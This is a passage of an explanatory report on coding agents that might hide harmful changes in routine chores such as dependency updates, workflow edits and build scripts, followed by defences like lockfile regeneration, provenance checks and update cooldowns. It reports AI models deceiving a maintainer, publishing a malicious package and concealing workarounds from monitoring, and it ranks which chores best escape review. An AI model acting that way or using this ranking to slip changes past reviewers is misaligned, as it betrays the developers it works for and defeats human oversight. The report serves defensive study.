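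The main reply to the sceptics is that nobody asked the agent to deceive. AISI gave it a technical problem, and it lied to a maintainer to try to solve it. AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people or the wider internet, because it assumed that alignment training made this unnecessary. But in the later simulations, each scenario named the target that was in scope, and Mythos 5 still targeted outsiders in most runs.

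The reply addresses the claim that the deception was part of the assignment, but not the point that an agent may never have a reason to deceive in ordinary tasks. Still, the two settings share some obstacles. A test that keeps failing or a missing permission can block a dependency update, and an agent determined to finish may look for a way around it.

### What do developers' risk reports say?

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes such workarounds within the company, where Anthropic's models do much of the programming. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5. When this model met a technical obstacle, it occasionally ignored instructions or common sense to get past it, usually without hiding what it did. Anthropic's automated monitoring found that in fewer than two in a million completions (0.0002%), the model was also dishonest about these actions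 or tried to make them harder to notice. A completion is a single response, and a long coding task contains many of them.

At that rate, ten million completions would include at most 20 such cases. The figure includes only cases that the monitoring caught. Elsewhere in the update, Anthropic links the active concealment to previous versions of the model. It found no evidence of a hidden goal behind any of it, and the behaviour looked like an effort to complete assigned work. AISI later gave a similar explanation for the July incident.

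The update also examines six ways a model could make serious harm more likely. One is to put backdoors into Anthropic's code that would help a future, hostile model. Anthropic rates three protections against this as moderate: the model's probable lack of inclination to do it, the company's monitoring, and its other security measures. People review changes before they enter the company's shared code, and another Claude model checks whether the changes match their descriptions.

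Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. This rating concerns actions that would contribute to very large harms, so a backdoor in a small company's web application would hardly affect it. The rating is also qualitative, and the update gives no probability that a particular change is harmful.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic held a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterward, in monitored use. It argues that developers should rely less on pre-release tests and more on gradual deployment and live monitoring.

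Results for the next model, Mythos 5, support that argument. In pre-release tests, Anthropic found its behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. In AISI's later scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted a delivery in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%. Part of the gap may be because many of Opus 4.8's runs ended early, but the pre-release tests probably missed something important about how Mythos 5 behaves when it is stuck.

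On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The news site Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that in one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, and explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

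In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to weak operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk due to misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

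Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) depends partly on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report lists the possibility that this claim is wrong among its limitations. The AISI incident is consistent with the claim, because Mythos 5 was willing to deceive but an outside developer saw through the pull request and AISI's security team noticed the traffic. The incident does more to weaken the argument that models lack the inclination to do such harm, so the report's case now depends more on detection.

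Independent scrutiny of these events is still limited. AISI designed the test that went wrong, and Anthropic made the model, so each has its own mistakes to explain. They analysed the events separately but shared their findings, and they largely agree on what Mythos 5 did. AISI was also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for review.

### Has a deployed agent done this on its own initiative?

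No public case shows a coding agent in ordinary use hiding a harmful change in maintenance work on its own initiative. In the AISI incident, one of the two closest examples, an agent deliberately concealed malicious code, but it was taking part in a hacking test and used a bug fix as cover. The other, Anthropic's April update, describes models concealing workarounds during real work, but it doesn't describe a malicious change disguised as routine maintenance.

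Investigators have looked for further cases, but not specifically for this kind. Anthropic's largest scan, of roughly 481 million transcripts, first selected those with signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed an agent that quietly weakened a configuration file in a private repository. Monitoring may also miss a harmful action when the agent's reasoning presents it as acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents.

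An ordinary software team would be even less likely to recognise such a case, because a restriction lost in a migration looks the same whether the agent dropped it deliberately or by mistake. Anthropic makes a similar point about models that might deliberately do poor work, since the results could look much like innocent errors. A single deliberate omission could therefore already be in a project's history, recorded as a fixed bug.

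## Which chores offer the most cover?

No deployed coding agent is publicly known to have chosen a chore as cover for a harmful change, so nobody can rank chores by how often agents have misused them. The next best evidence is how reviewers treat agents' honest maintenance work and what human attackers have done with each kind of change.

### How agents' routine changes fare in review

In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) examined 33,580 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. Projects merged 67.77% of the 2,383 that changed a CI configuration file, compared with 71.80% of the others. Almost all the CI changes (96.77%) were to GitHub's own workflow files. Automated runs succeeded about as often on pull requests with a workflow change (75.59%) as on those without one (74.87%).

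The agents differed from one another much more than the two kinds of change did:

| Agent | CI changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 77.01% | 82.89% |
| Devin | 63.37% | 52.52% |
| Claude Code | 61.02% | 58.90% |
| Cursor | 60.00% | 65.74% |
| GitHub Copilot | 58.67% | 40.92% |

Three of the five agents had higher merge rates for CI changes than for other changes, even though CI changes had a lower merge rate overall. Codex is the likely reason. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) counted 21,799 Codex pull requests in the same collection, about 65% of the total. Codex had the highest merge rates and edited configuration files least often, so it raised the average for everything except CI changes. The overall four-point gap is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are stricter about CI changes.

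Another large study seems to contradict Ghaleb's figures. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python projects. The results for different tasks rest on only the 9,428 that came from agents. The researchers divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. In most of these parts, projects merged at least 80% of agents' changes to workflows, build settings and dependencies, and often more than 90%. They also merged documentation and typo fixes at high rates. Changes to JSON templates, which are structured configuration and data files, had a merge rate of about 60% or less in at least one part.

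Most of the difference probably comes from how the researchers sorted the pull requests. Ghaleb classified them by the files they changed, so a large new feature that also added a line to a workflow counted as a CI change. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues classified them by subject, using a language model's summary of each title and description, so their workflow category should contain mainly pull requests meant to change a workflow. A maintainer can accept one of those without also having to accept a new feature.

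Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also excluded open pull requests from their merge rates, while Ghaleb's totals include them. Pham and Ghaleb, who excluded them too, got an overall merge rate of 76.80%, compared with 71.5% from Ghaleb's totals. Counting open pull requests therefore explains about five points of the gap of more than 20. Codex's share of the agents' pull requests doesn't help explain the rest, because it was about the same in both studies. The restriction to Python projects may have had some effect, but neither study measured it.

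Both results can therefore be right. Maintainers readily accept pull requests that contain only maintenance, but are more hesitant about ones that mix a workflow edit with other work.

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied pull requests that changed both application code and deployment files, meaning workflows, server settings and other files that control how the software is built and run. They took merged pull requests from June and July 2025 from two collections. They paired each mixed pull request with another by the same agent, which changed a similar number of application files but no deployment files. The larger collection yielded 687 pairs and the smaller yielded 80.

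In the larger collection, 43.1% of the mixed pull requests were merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, compared with 56.2% in the smaller. Half of these unreviewed changes were merged within about 30 minutes. When someone else did comment or review, the median time to merge was 49.80 hours in the larger collection and 15.59 hours in the smaller.

It isn't clear whether the deployment files made reviewers more or less attentive. In the larger collection, mixed changes went unreviewed slightly less often than application-only changes (43.1% versus 47.2%). In the smaller collection, they went unreviewed more often (56.2% versus 42.5%), but with only 80 pairs, that difference could be due to chance.

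Soualhi and Suleiman have better evidence that reviewers treat agents and people differently. Only 19.0% of comparable mixed changes by people went unreviewed. Among contributors without permission to change the repository themselves, people got a review 82.7% of the time and agents 63.6%. They attribute this gap to the agent label itself because it remained after they adjusted for the size of the change and the popularity of the project. But the developer who started the agent may have already read its work, which would leave no trace on GitHub.

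### Why a merge rate does not measure scrutiny

Every pull request in Soualhi and Suleiman's study was merged, but some went through several rounds of review and others had none. A merge isn't evidence that anyone read the change, because a person or an auto-merge rule can accept it unread.

Codex, for example, had the highest merge rates in Ghaleb's study. In Soualhi and Suleiman's larger collection, it made 16,935 of the 21,855 merged pull requests and accounted for 90.2% of those that nobody else had reviewed. These figures imply that about 92% of its merged pull requests had no outside comment or review, compared with roughly a third for the other agents together. Many developers may check Codex's work before they open the pull request, but its high merge rate is not evidence that its changes survived close inspection.

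Low merge rates are just as ambiguous. Projects merge a smaller share of CI changes, which Ghaleb suggests may mean that these changes face slightly more scrutiny. But projects also close pull requests because someone else has fixed the problem, the proposal is out of date, or nobody wants the feature.

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tested whether a statistical model could predict acceptance and review effort from what is visible when a pull request opens, such as the length of its description and the number of files it changes. The model predicted acceptance with an F1 score above 0.95 out of 1, but if projects accept four out of five pull requests, a model that always predicts acceptance scores about 0.89. The researchers' model was much worse at predicting the number of comments and the time to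 merge, which they think depend heavily on who is available and how the team works. So even a reliable forecast that a project will accept a change is little help in predicting how much attention the change will get.

Comments are better evidence than merges that a maintainer read a change, but a maintainer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong may merge it without commenting. The share of changes without comments is therefore an upper limit on the share that nobody read.

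### What reviewers overlook

Build files get little discussion. *Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) analysed 502,931 sets of changes. A Never Work in Theory blog post of the same title (2023) reports that the changes came from the Eclipse and Qt projects, and that reviewers were less than half as likely to discuss a build file as application code. When reviewers did comment on build files, they were more likely to point out a defect.

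That last result suggests that reviewers skip build files for some reason other than a lack of defects. It could also mean that they comment on a build file only when something looks wrong, which would raise the share of comments that report defects. According to the same post, a major obstacle is that many developers don't understand build systems well and aren't very interested in them.

Even an interested reviewer may read a whole edit to a build file without seeing what it does to the finished program. *Does Impact Analysis Support the Review of Changes to Build Specifications?* notes that automated quality checks rarely cover build files, and that a change to one often has effects far beyond the edited lines.

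*A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of the research, reports that files with a history of problems, and files that later turned out to be defective, often received less rigorous review than clean ones. It also reports that security came up infrequently in reviews.

The evidence on tests is more detailed. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, examined 68,892 reviewed pull requests from six large projects. When a pull request changed both the program and its tests, reviewers commented on 35.90% of the program files and 26.71% of the test files. When it changed only one kind of file, the rates were nearly equal, at 39.27% and 38.06%. Reviewers evidently consider tests worth their attention, but neglect them when the same pull request contains something more interesting. Agent instruction files may have the same problem, since Yang and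 colleagues found that most edits to them arrive alongside other changes.

Sun and colleagues also asked whether reviewers paid less attention to tests once GitHub's automated workflows began running them. In two of the projects, pandas and Spark, review of test files dropped as soon as the project adopted the workflows. Across all six projects, however, there was no statistically significant shift in attention toward program files. The shift became significant only when the researchers excluded the code editor VS Code, whose reviewers had hardly ever commented on tests. The idea that automation makes people neglect tests is plausible, but these results support it only modestly.

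These figures are for test code, which people can read. Test data, such as the compressed files that hid part of the xz backdoor, is often unreadable, and Sun and colleagues did not measure attention to it separately. Reviewers probably don't examine it more closely than they examine test code.

The best evidence on generated files comes from interviews by Gamage and colleagues. Despite complaints that lockfiles are unreadable, some developers check what a change brings in. One said they questioned whether each dependency was needed, and had once persuaded a collaborator to copy a single file instead of importing a whole package.

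Reviewers can more easily question an unfamiliar package than a new version of a familiar one. Only 25.5% of the ag

ents' dependency changes that Singla and colleagues classified were version updates, and the rest were additions or removals. Agents' dependency work overall therefore offers somewhat less cover than the typical proposal from an update bot.

### How well agents describe their chores

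A reviewer who doesn't read a whole diff relies on its description. In Gong and colleagues' study, few of the agents' chores had descriptions that poorly matched the code changes.

The merge rate for those badly described chores is more worrying. Projects merged 45.8% of them, compared with 27.7% of badly described features and 17.7% of badly described bug fixes. A misleading description seems to be less of an obstacle when the change is a chore. But this rests on only 24 chores, 11 of which were merged, and the mix of agents may explain some of the difference. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 badly described changes, and projects merged only 3.4% of those 234. If few of the badly described chores came from Copilot, their merge rate would look high for that reason alone.

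The mix of agents also affects the overall share of omissions. They made up 22.0% of all faults, a figure lowered by the many Copilot descriptions that claimed work the agent hadn't done. The share was 52.8% for Cursor, 41.9% for Codex and 41.0% for Devin. For teams that use those three agents, omissions are a bigger concern than false claims of work.

Pham and Ghaleb found that agents' messages for individual commits matched the code better than people's did, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For whole pull requests, agents did slightly worse than people, at 0.86 against 0.88. They conclude that agents describe individual steps precisely but are less good at summarizing the whole, and reviewers usually see the summary first.

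However, the score for whole pull requests compares the description with the commit messages, not with the code. An agent that left a change out of both could still score well. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* compares descriptions with diffs, but on one of its measures the average was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, so nearly every description scores high. Reviewers can't use any of these scores to confirm that a description is complete.

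### The PHP commits labelled as typo fixes

Small text fixes look the most innocent of any chore, and one well-known attack imitated them. PHP is a programming language that runs 79% of websites, according to Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Added—But Found—in PHP* (2021). On March 28, 2021, someone added a backdoor to its source code under the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, PHP's founder, with a commit message that described the change as a minor typo fix.

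PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) reports that Nikita Popov, one of the main maintainers, quickly spotted the commit and reverted it. Seven hours later the attacker restored the backdoor, this time in Popov's name, and another maintainer, Levi Morrison, removed it. The backdoor was gone for good within 12 hours, and no release contained it.

The attacker didn't need anyone's approval. Nikita Popov (2021) first announced that everything pointed to a break-in at the server that held PHP's code, rather than a stolen account. The maintainers later changed their minds, and PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net* (2021) reports that the likely weak point was an outdated system for managing developers' accounts, and that the attacker might have obtained its user database. Under either explanation, the change went straight into the repository,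 as in most of the workflow campaigns, so the label could only have delayed discovery.

Labeling the commit a typo fix didn't delay the backdoor's discovery for long. The commit added 11 lines of code, which a typo fix wouldn't need. PHP.Watch remarks that the attacker wasn't really trying to disguise the backdoor. Anyone who opened the diff could see that the commit message was false, whereas a harmful change in a dependency update or a compressed test file is harder to recognize from the diff.

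This is a single case in a project with attentive maintainers, and a similar commit might last longer where nobody looks at the history. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that reviewers readily accept typo fixes. But a reviewer can check an entire text fix in a few seconds, and a genuine fix can't do much damage unless it changes an agent instruction file.

### Comparing the chores

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. The last column shows how well documented the harm is, not how much cover the chore offers.

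| Chore | Expected | Little read | Effect hard to see in the diff | Reach | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency update | High | High in many projects | High: the new code is elsewhere | High: the application's access, sometimes CI secrets | Strong: several attacks reached users through ordinary updates |
| Workflow edit | Medium | Mixed evidence | Medium: readable, but may call outside code | Very high: secrets and releases | Strong for stolen accounts, weak for edits that passed review |
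| Build script | Medium | High | High: effects spread beyond the edited lines | High: controls what the finished program contains | One detailed case, xz |
| Configuration migration | Low: rare and planned | Unknown | High: a lost setting is one line among hundreds | Medium to very high, depending on the settings | No known case |
| Test data | Low in most projects, high in some | Probably high | Very high if the file is binary | Low unless something else uses it | One detailed case, xz |
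| Small text fix | High | Probably high | Low | Low, except in agent instruction files | One case, PHP, caught within hours |

**Dependency updates offer the most cover.** They are the only chore that rates high on all four properties, and the axios attack showed how quickly a harmful update can get in. Plain version updates offer more cover than added packages, for the reason given above.

**Workflow edits come second, narrowly ahead of build scripts.** A workflow is usually short and readable, which makes harmful changes harder to hide, but few files in a repository have as much reach. Soualhi and Suleiman also point out that when a pull request edits the workflow that tests it, a passing result is no longer independent evidence that the change is safe. Reviewers therefore can't rely on the tests as they might for other chores.

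Build scripts might well belong in second place, because their effects are harder to trace and the evidence that reviewers neglect them is better. But that evidence compares build files with application code, not with workflows. Soualhi and Suleiman offer a rough comparison between workflows and scripts. In their larger collection, mixed pull requests that changed automation scripts averaged 3.11 rounds of outside review, and those that changed CI files averaged 2.22. In the smaller collection the averages were 3.42 and 0.88, though few pull requests there contained scripts. Automation scripts aren't quite the same as build files, so this comparison only slightly favors ranking workflows above build scripts.

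**Configuration migrations rank fourth, though this placement is the least certain.** They could hide a harmful change better than anything except a binary file, but they are rare and tend to attract attention. No incident confirms or contradicts this reasoning.

**Test data ranks fifth.** A binary test file is unreadable but does nothing on its own, which is why the xz attacker also needed an altered build script. A new one also stands out in a project that has no reason to collect strange files. Test data should rank higher for a compression library or an image editor, where such files are expected.

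**Small text fixes are last,** provided that the diff contains only text and the text isn't an instruction to an agent.

Workflow edits rank first if the main concern is the worst possible outcome, because they can expose a publishing key, which can affect everyone who uses the software.

### Where the order could be wrong

This ranking relies mainly on the properties of each chore, not on incident counts, because only the incidents that someone caught are known. Security companies scan the package registries, but nobody outside a company scans its private build scripts. Dependency updates may therefore have a strong record of incidents partly because many people are looking for them, and migrations may have no recorded incidents because nobody is looking.

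Most of the attackers were people, and they chose chores that suited them, such as one-file edits that work in any repository. A coding agent works inside one project. If an agent set out to do harm, a dependency update would help it only if a harmful release already existed, whereas workflows, build scripts and migrated settings are all in its repository. Those chores should probably rank above dependency updates in that case. The table's order fits the better-documented cases, in which an outsider disguises an attack or an agent installs a bad package in good faith.

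The figures on agents are also getting old. Soualhi and Suleiman's pull requests date from mid-2025, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025. Agents did comparatively few chores then. In Pham and Ghaleb's data, chores (13.32%) and build changes (9.60%) were the third and fourth most common tasks for people, while agents' were documentation and tests. Reviewers who now see agents' maintenance work every day may have become more trusting or more careful.

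Almost all of this research covers popular open-source projects, where strangers propose changes and the discussion is public. Soualhi and Suleiman warn that their results may not apply to companies with their own build systems and specialist operations teams. A company can require a second person to approve every workflow change, which would make workflow edits much weaker cover. But the networking company that Kansab and colleagues studied had even less recorded review of build and configuration changes than of library updates. A company like it would have reason to rank build scripts as the best cover.

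## What checks fit each kind of chore?

A reviewer who can't judge a chore by reading it can often repeat it. If an agent regenerated a lockfile or converted a configuration file with a standard tool, the same inputs should give the same output. The reviewer or an automated service can rerun the step and compare the results. A match shows that the change is exactly what the step produces. It doesn't show that the inputs were safe, so someone also has to check where they came from.

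Some chores, such as writing a new release workflow, have no single correct result, so nobody can check them by recomputing it. The better protection for these changes is to limit who can make them and what the changed code can access.

### Regenerating a lockfile

The pull request that moves the date library from 4.1 to 4.2 is a good candidate for repetition:

1. Start from the manifest and lockfile on the main branch, and copy over only the manifest line that the pull request changes.
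2. Have the package manager update the lockfile on a machine that holds no secrets, with install scripts switched off.
3. Compare the result with the lockfile in the pull request.
4. If the two match, read the names of any packages that the old lockfile did not contain.

Here the files match, and the fourth step leaves only the time-zone package to consider. The reviewer still has to decide whether to trust its publisher, but no longer has to read hundreds of generated lines.

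Comparing the agent's lockfile with one regenerated from the manifest catches hand-edited entries, packages that don't follow from the manifest, and downloads from unexpected addresses. It can also flag a legitimate lockfile if a new version of an indirect dependency came out after the agent did its work. Some package managers can ignore everything published after a chosen time, which prevents most of these false alarms.

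Regenerating the lockfile would not have exposed the axios attack, because the package manager would have fetched the same malicious release and produced the same lockfile. Only the fourth step would have revealed a clue, an unfamiliar package less than a day old.

Install scripts are becoming less of a danger during this check. Version 12 of npm disables them by default and lets developers approve the ones they need, according to GitHub's list of the supply-chain protections it introduced in 2026. The isolated machine is still worth having, because the code in the malicious Agent Framework releases ran whenever Python started.

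### Checking where a release came from

A provenance record ties a published package to a repository, a commit and the workflow that built it. A reviewer compares the new version's record with the old version's. If both list the same repository and workflow, the release followed its usual route. If the old version had a record and the new one has none, the update should wait until someone finds out why. Axios 1.14.0 had provenance and 1.14.1 did not, so an automatic comparison could have flagged the release immediately, without any knowledge of the malware.

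A missing provenance record is a warning sign only if the package used to have one. Harmful code can still have a valid record, because the record shows where a release came from, not whether its code is safe. Tiledesk's maintainer published releases from a repository that already contained a malicious commit, and provenance records would have correctly traced those releases to that repository.

Some developers would prefer a signature from the package's author. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) quotes a commenter, lrvick, who had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. lrvick could then have reset the password and sent code to roughly 70,000 companies. Requiring a signature from a key that only the author held would have prevented this. Another commenter, acdha, replied that a compromised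 build system will sign malicious packages too. The xz case supports this point, because Jia Tan's signature on the malicious archive was genuine. Signing helps against someone who takes over an account, but not against someone who also controls the author's computer or has become a legitimate maintainer.

### Which updates can merge themselves?

The generator-jhipster project automatically merged the malicious axios release under a rule that accepted any Dependabot update except a new major version. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* reproduces the rule. It is a sensible way to avoid broken software, since major versions are the ones that may require rewritten code, but a poor security check because the publisher chooses the version number. The attacker numbered the malicious release 1.14.1, so it qualified for auto-merge.

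A project can limit auto-merge to updates that meet four conditions: the release has been public for a set time, the lockfile regenerates identically, no new package appears, and the provenance follows the usual pattern. Axios 1.14.1 would have met only the lockfile condition. More updates would then need human review, because legitimate releases also add packages.

Limiting auto-merge does not stop an update's code from running during testing, before the merge. The workflow that tests updates should therefore have no publishing keys or cloud credentials.

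### Would a one-day wait have been enough?

A waiting period keeps a project from adopting a version until it has been public for a set time. Axios 1.14.1 appeared at 00:21 UTC on March 31, and npm removed it at 03:15 that day, about 21 hours before a project with a 24-hour waiting period could have adopted it. Such a project would have stayed on 1.14.0.

The same arithmetic applies to other attacks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes a September 2025 attack in which a maintainer's npm credentials were stolen and malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages were then available for roughly two hours. Datadog, a security and monitoring company, gives a figure of around four hours for the s1ngularity attack.

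| Attack | Time from release to removal or discovery | Avoided by a one-day wait? | Avoided by a 30-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Under an hour | Yes | Yes |
| chalk and debug | About two hours | Yes | Yes |
| axios | Just under three hours | Yes | Yes |
| s1ngularity | About four hours | Yes | Yes |
| xz | 34 days | No | No |
| event-stream | More than two months | No | No |

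Most well-known attacks resemble the first four. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a study of ten attacks from 2024 and 2025 by William Woodruff, a developer who helped popularise waiting periods. He found that attackers usually had less than a week before someone detected them, and estimated that waiting a week or two would cut exposure by 80% to 90%. GitHub chose three days for Dependabot after considering a review of 21 widely reported incidents, most of which a wait could have filtered out. Both samples contain only attacks that someone discovered, so they can't show how well a wait protects against backdoors that are still hidden. GitHub accepts that a wait does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems.

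A minimum age for dependency versions does little when an attacker alters versions that already exist. *Dependency cooldowns* makes this point about the Trivy attack, where the affected versions were old enough to pass any age limit.

A one-day wait also delays security fixes by a day, unless the project exempts them. Dependabot exempts them, but GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* warns that this works only in repositories where someone has turned on security updates, along with the alerts and dependency list they rely on. The exemption depends on a published disclosure of the vulnerability, so a fix that a maintainer releases without one waits like any other version.

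People disagree about how much a day's delay matters. In the comments on Brockmeier's article, roc argues that language models can now use a fix to quickly work out how to exploit the flaw, and that websites and consumer applications need such fixes at once. kleptog replies that most reported vulnerabilities don't affect a given system because other parts of it already block them. Both can be right about their own software. For an application exposed to the internet, the exemption for security fixes is worth setting up before the wait itself.

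A waiting period set in an update bot such as Dependabot doesn't stop a developer or coding agent from installing a release by hand a minute after publication. GitGuardian recommends setting the wait in every package manager on a developer's computer, including unused ones, because an agent may pick a tool the team hasn't configured. An agent can still override the setting, but is less likely to do so by accident. Configuring every tool is tedious, partly because package managers and update tools use at least ten different names for the setting, a finding by developer Andrew Nesbitt that Brockmeier reports. Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) relays a request for one global setting that every tool would follow.

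When new releases are subject to a waiting period, tools that push agents toward the newest release, like the one built by Sharma and colleagues, should instead direct them to the newest one that has passed the wait.

### If everyone waits, who finds the problem?

Cal Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns depend on other people getting hacked first. He argues that if everyone waited three days, everyone would encounter the malicious release on the fourth day.

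Discovering malicious releases does not have to depend on victims. In a discussion of the essay that carlana posted on the forum Lobsters, Woodruff says that security companies have a financial reason to find malware quickly, and that parties scanning packages detected the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises. Both compromises had victims, but their discovery did not depend on them. Endor Labs also detected each malicious Agent Framework release within three minutes, and The Stack's *Secret-printing code, phishing attempts flagged on GitHub* credits StepSecurity with spotting the altered tj-actions code.

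GitHub, which owns the npm registry, also finds or records a large share of malicious npm packages. It published more than 6,500 advisories about them in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day. When it began importing reports from a public malware database run by the Open Source Security Foundation, more than half of the new npm entries each month had come from GitHub's own advisories, according to its article *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*. These figures don't show who first noticed each package, since an advisory may begin with a user's complaint. But scanners can examine a release as soon as it is public, whether or not anyone has installed it.

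The objection that attacks would be discovered later if everyone waited to update is stronger for attacks that scanners miss. Freund found the xz backdoor because he was running the new version, and a warning message that appeared during use led someone to the event-stream code. But both discoveries took weeks or months, so waiting a few days would have made little difference to those who waited or to anyone else. Some people will always want the newest version in any case.

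Paterson would rather have the registry hold each new release in an upload queue, where scanners and volunteers examine it some days before everyone else receives it. Debian already holds packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing edition. A queue would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods and would give maintainers time to notice a release they did not make. Woodruff agrees that queues would be better but thinks instant publication is hard to take away once developers expect it. Queues would also need an exception for urgent fixes, which an attacker might try to use.

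### Workflows: who may change them, and who may run them?

GitHub and similar services let a project name owners for particular files and block a merge until one of them approves. The rule should cover the workflow folder, the build scripts, agent instruction files and the list of owners itself. The approver should be someone other than the developer whose agent made the change.

Old settings can undermine a rule that requires approval for pull requests. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, recounts that GitHub originally let workflows approve pull requests, which was enough to satisfy such a rule. GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022 but left the permissive option on to avoid breaking existing projects. The token that each workflow automatically receives has been read-only by default since February 2023, but only in new organisations and repositories.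 A team with an older repository has to check both settings itself.

Approval before merging comes too late if an edited workflow has already run on a side branch. GitHub's new execution rules address this by separating permission to change code from permission to start workflows. Administrators can choose which people, roles and programs may start a run, and can allow or exclude Dependabot and Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. Without such a rule, anyone with write access can start one. A team could let an agent upload its work to a branch and have a person start the tests after reading any workflow changes. This would delay the agent's test results, so a team may want to do it only for repositories whose workflows hold valuable secrets.

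TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) suggests that the person releasing a held run look at who started it, what changed in the workflow folder, which permissions it requests and whether it downloads unfamiliar code. The same four checks suit a pull request that edits a workflow.

Coding agents have their own permission settings, which may make them ask before editing a file or running a command. These settings vary between products and versions, and the developer running the agent can often loosen them. Rules in the repository apply whichever agent the developer uses. If an agent connects to GitHub as an app, a team can also limit its access from the start. GitHub (2026) added narrower permissions for apps in October.

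### Keeping secrets away from edited workflows

The simplest way to protect a permanent publishing key is to replace it with trusted publishing. The registry accepts releases from a named workflow and issues a short-lived credential each time, so there is no permanent key to steal. GitHub calls removing permanent credentials the most effective single step against these attacks. A harmful edit to the release workflow could still lead to a harmful release, so changes to that file need an owner's approval even when it holds no key.

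With staged publishing, a workflow submits the new version to npm, and a maintainer releases it after logging in with a second factor. An attacker who controls the workflow must also get past the maintainer's login. Staged publishing might not have stopped the axios attack, in which the attacker controlled the maintainer's computer. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that can submit a version but not publish it. These tokens suit an agent that prepares releases, but anyone holding one can still do some damage, for example by changing which existing version users receive by default.

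For secrets that a project can't remove, GitHub's March 2026 roadmap proposed a more direct remedy, which was to tie each secret to a particular workflow, branch or other context so that an unexpected or modified workflow would not receive it. GitHub also planned to stop letting everyone with write access manage secrets. The GhostAction campaign added fake audit workflows as new files to obtain existing secrets, which this design would have withheld. GitHub aimed to release a public preview of the scoped secrets within three to six months, but its later list of completed changes does not include them.

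### Pinning the tools a workflow uses

In workflow maintenance, a reviewer can recompute only the action updates, and only if the workflow pins each action to an exact commit rather than a movable label. GitHub administrators can enforce this by making any workflow fail if it uses an action without a full commit identifier.

Pinning has two weaknesses. A pinned action may call other actions by movable labels, so those can still change. An update bot can also undo the protection, as GitGuardian found during the Trivy attack, when Renovate replaced pinned commits with malicious ones while the version stayed the same. The proposed edit often started the altered workflow before anyone had reviewed it. GitGuardian advises configuring Renovate to change the commit only when the version changes, which would have prevented some of these compromises. Human reviewers can apply the same test, since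 a new commit under an old version number means someone has moved the label.

Workflow lockfiles pin nested actions as well as the ones a workflow calls directly. A tool records the exact commit of every action in the lockfile, and GitHub then runs only those commits. GitHub introduced lockfiles as a preview on October 14 (GitHub, 2026) and made them generally available two weeks later (GitHub, 2026). A CI job can check whether the lockfile is up to date with the workflow. When Dependabot proposes a new version of an action, it regenerates that action's lockfile entry in the same pull request.

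*Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026) converts a small workflow by replacing two long commit identifiers with readable version numbers and moving the commits to the lockfile. The workflow is easier to read, but the commits that determine what runs are now in a generated file, which reviewers tend to skip. Teams that adopt these lockfiles should run the automated check on every pull request. GitHub cautions that locking an action doesn't establish whether it is safe, so someone has to examine the action before recording it in the lockfile.

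Pinned projects also miss automatic fixes. In June, GitHub changed its standard checkout action, which copies a project's code into a CI job, to refuse outsiders' code in several risky situations. Workflows that used a supported general version label received the fix automatically. Those pinned to a commit or a precise version had to update, according to TechRepublic. Pinning is still the better choice for most workflows if a bot proposes updates and someone accepts them.

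### What did GitHub change in 2026, and what is still open?

Many of GitHub's changes altered defaults, so they protect projects whose maintainers never read the announcements. The changes that require a decision generally give stronger protection.

| Change | Status | On by default? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer checkout action | June | Yes | Pinned workflows need an update, and projects can opt out |
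| Shared build cache read-only for less trusted workflows | June | Yes | Trusted workflows can still change it |
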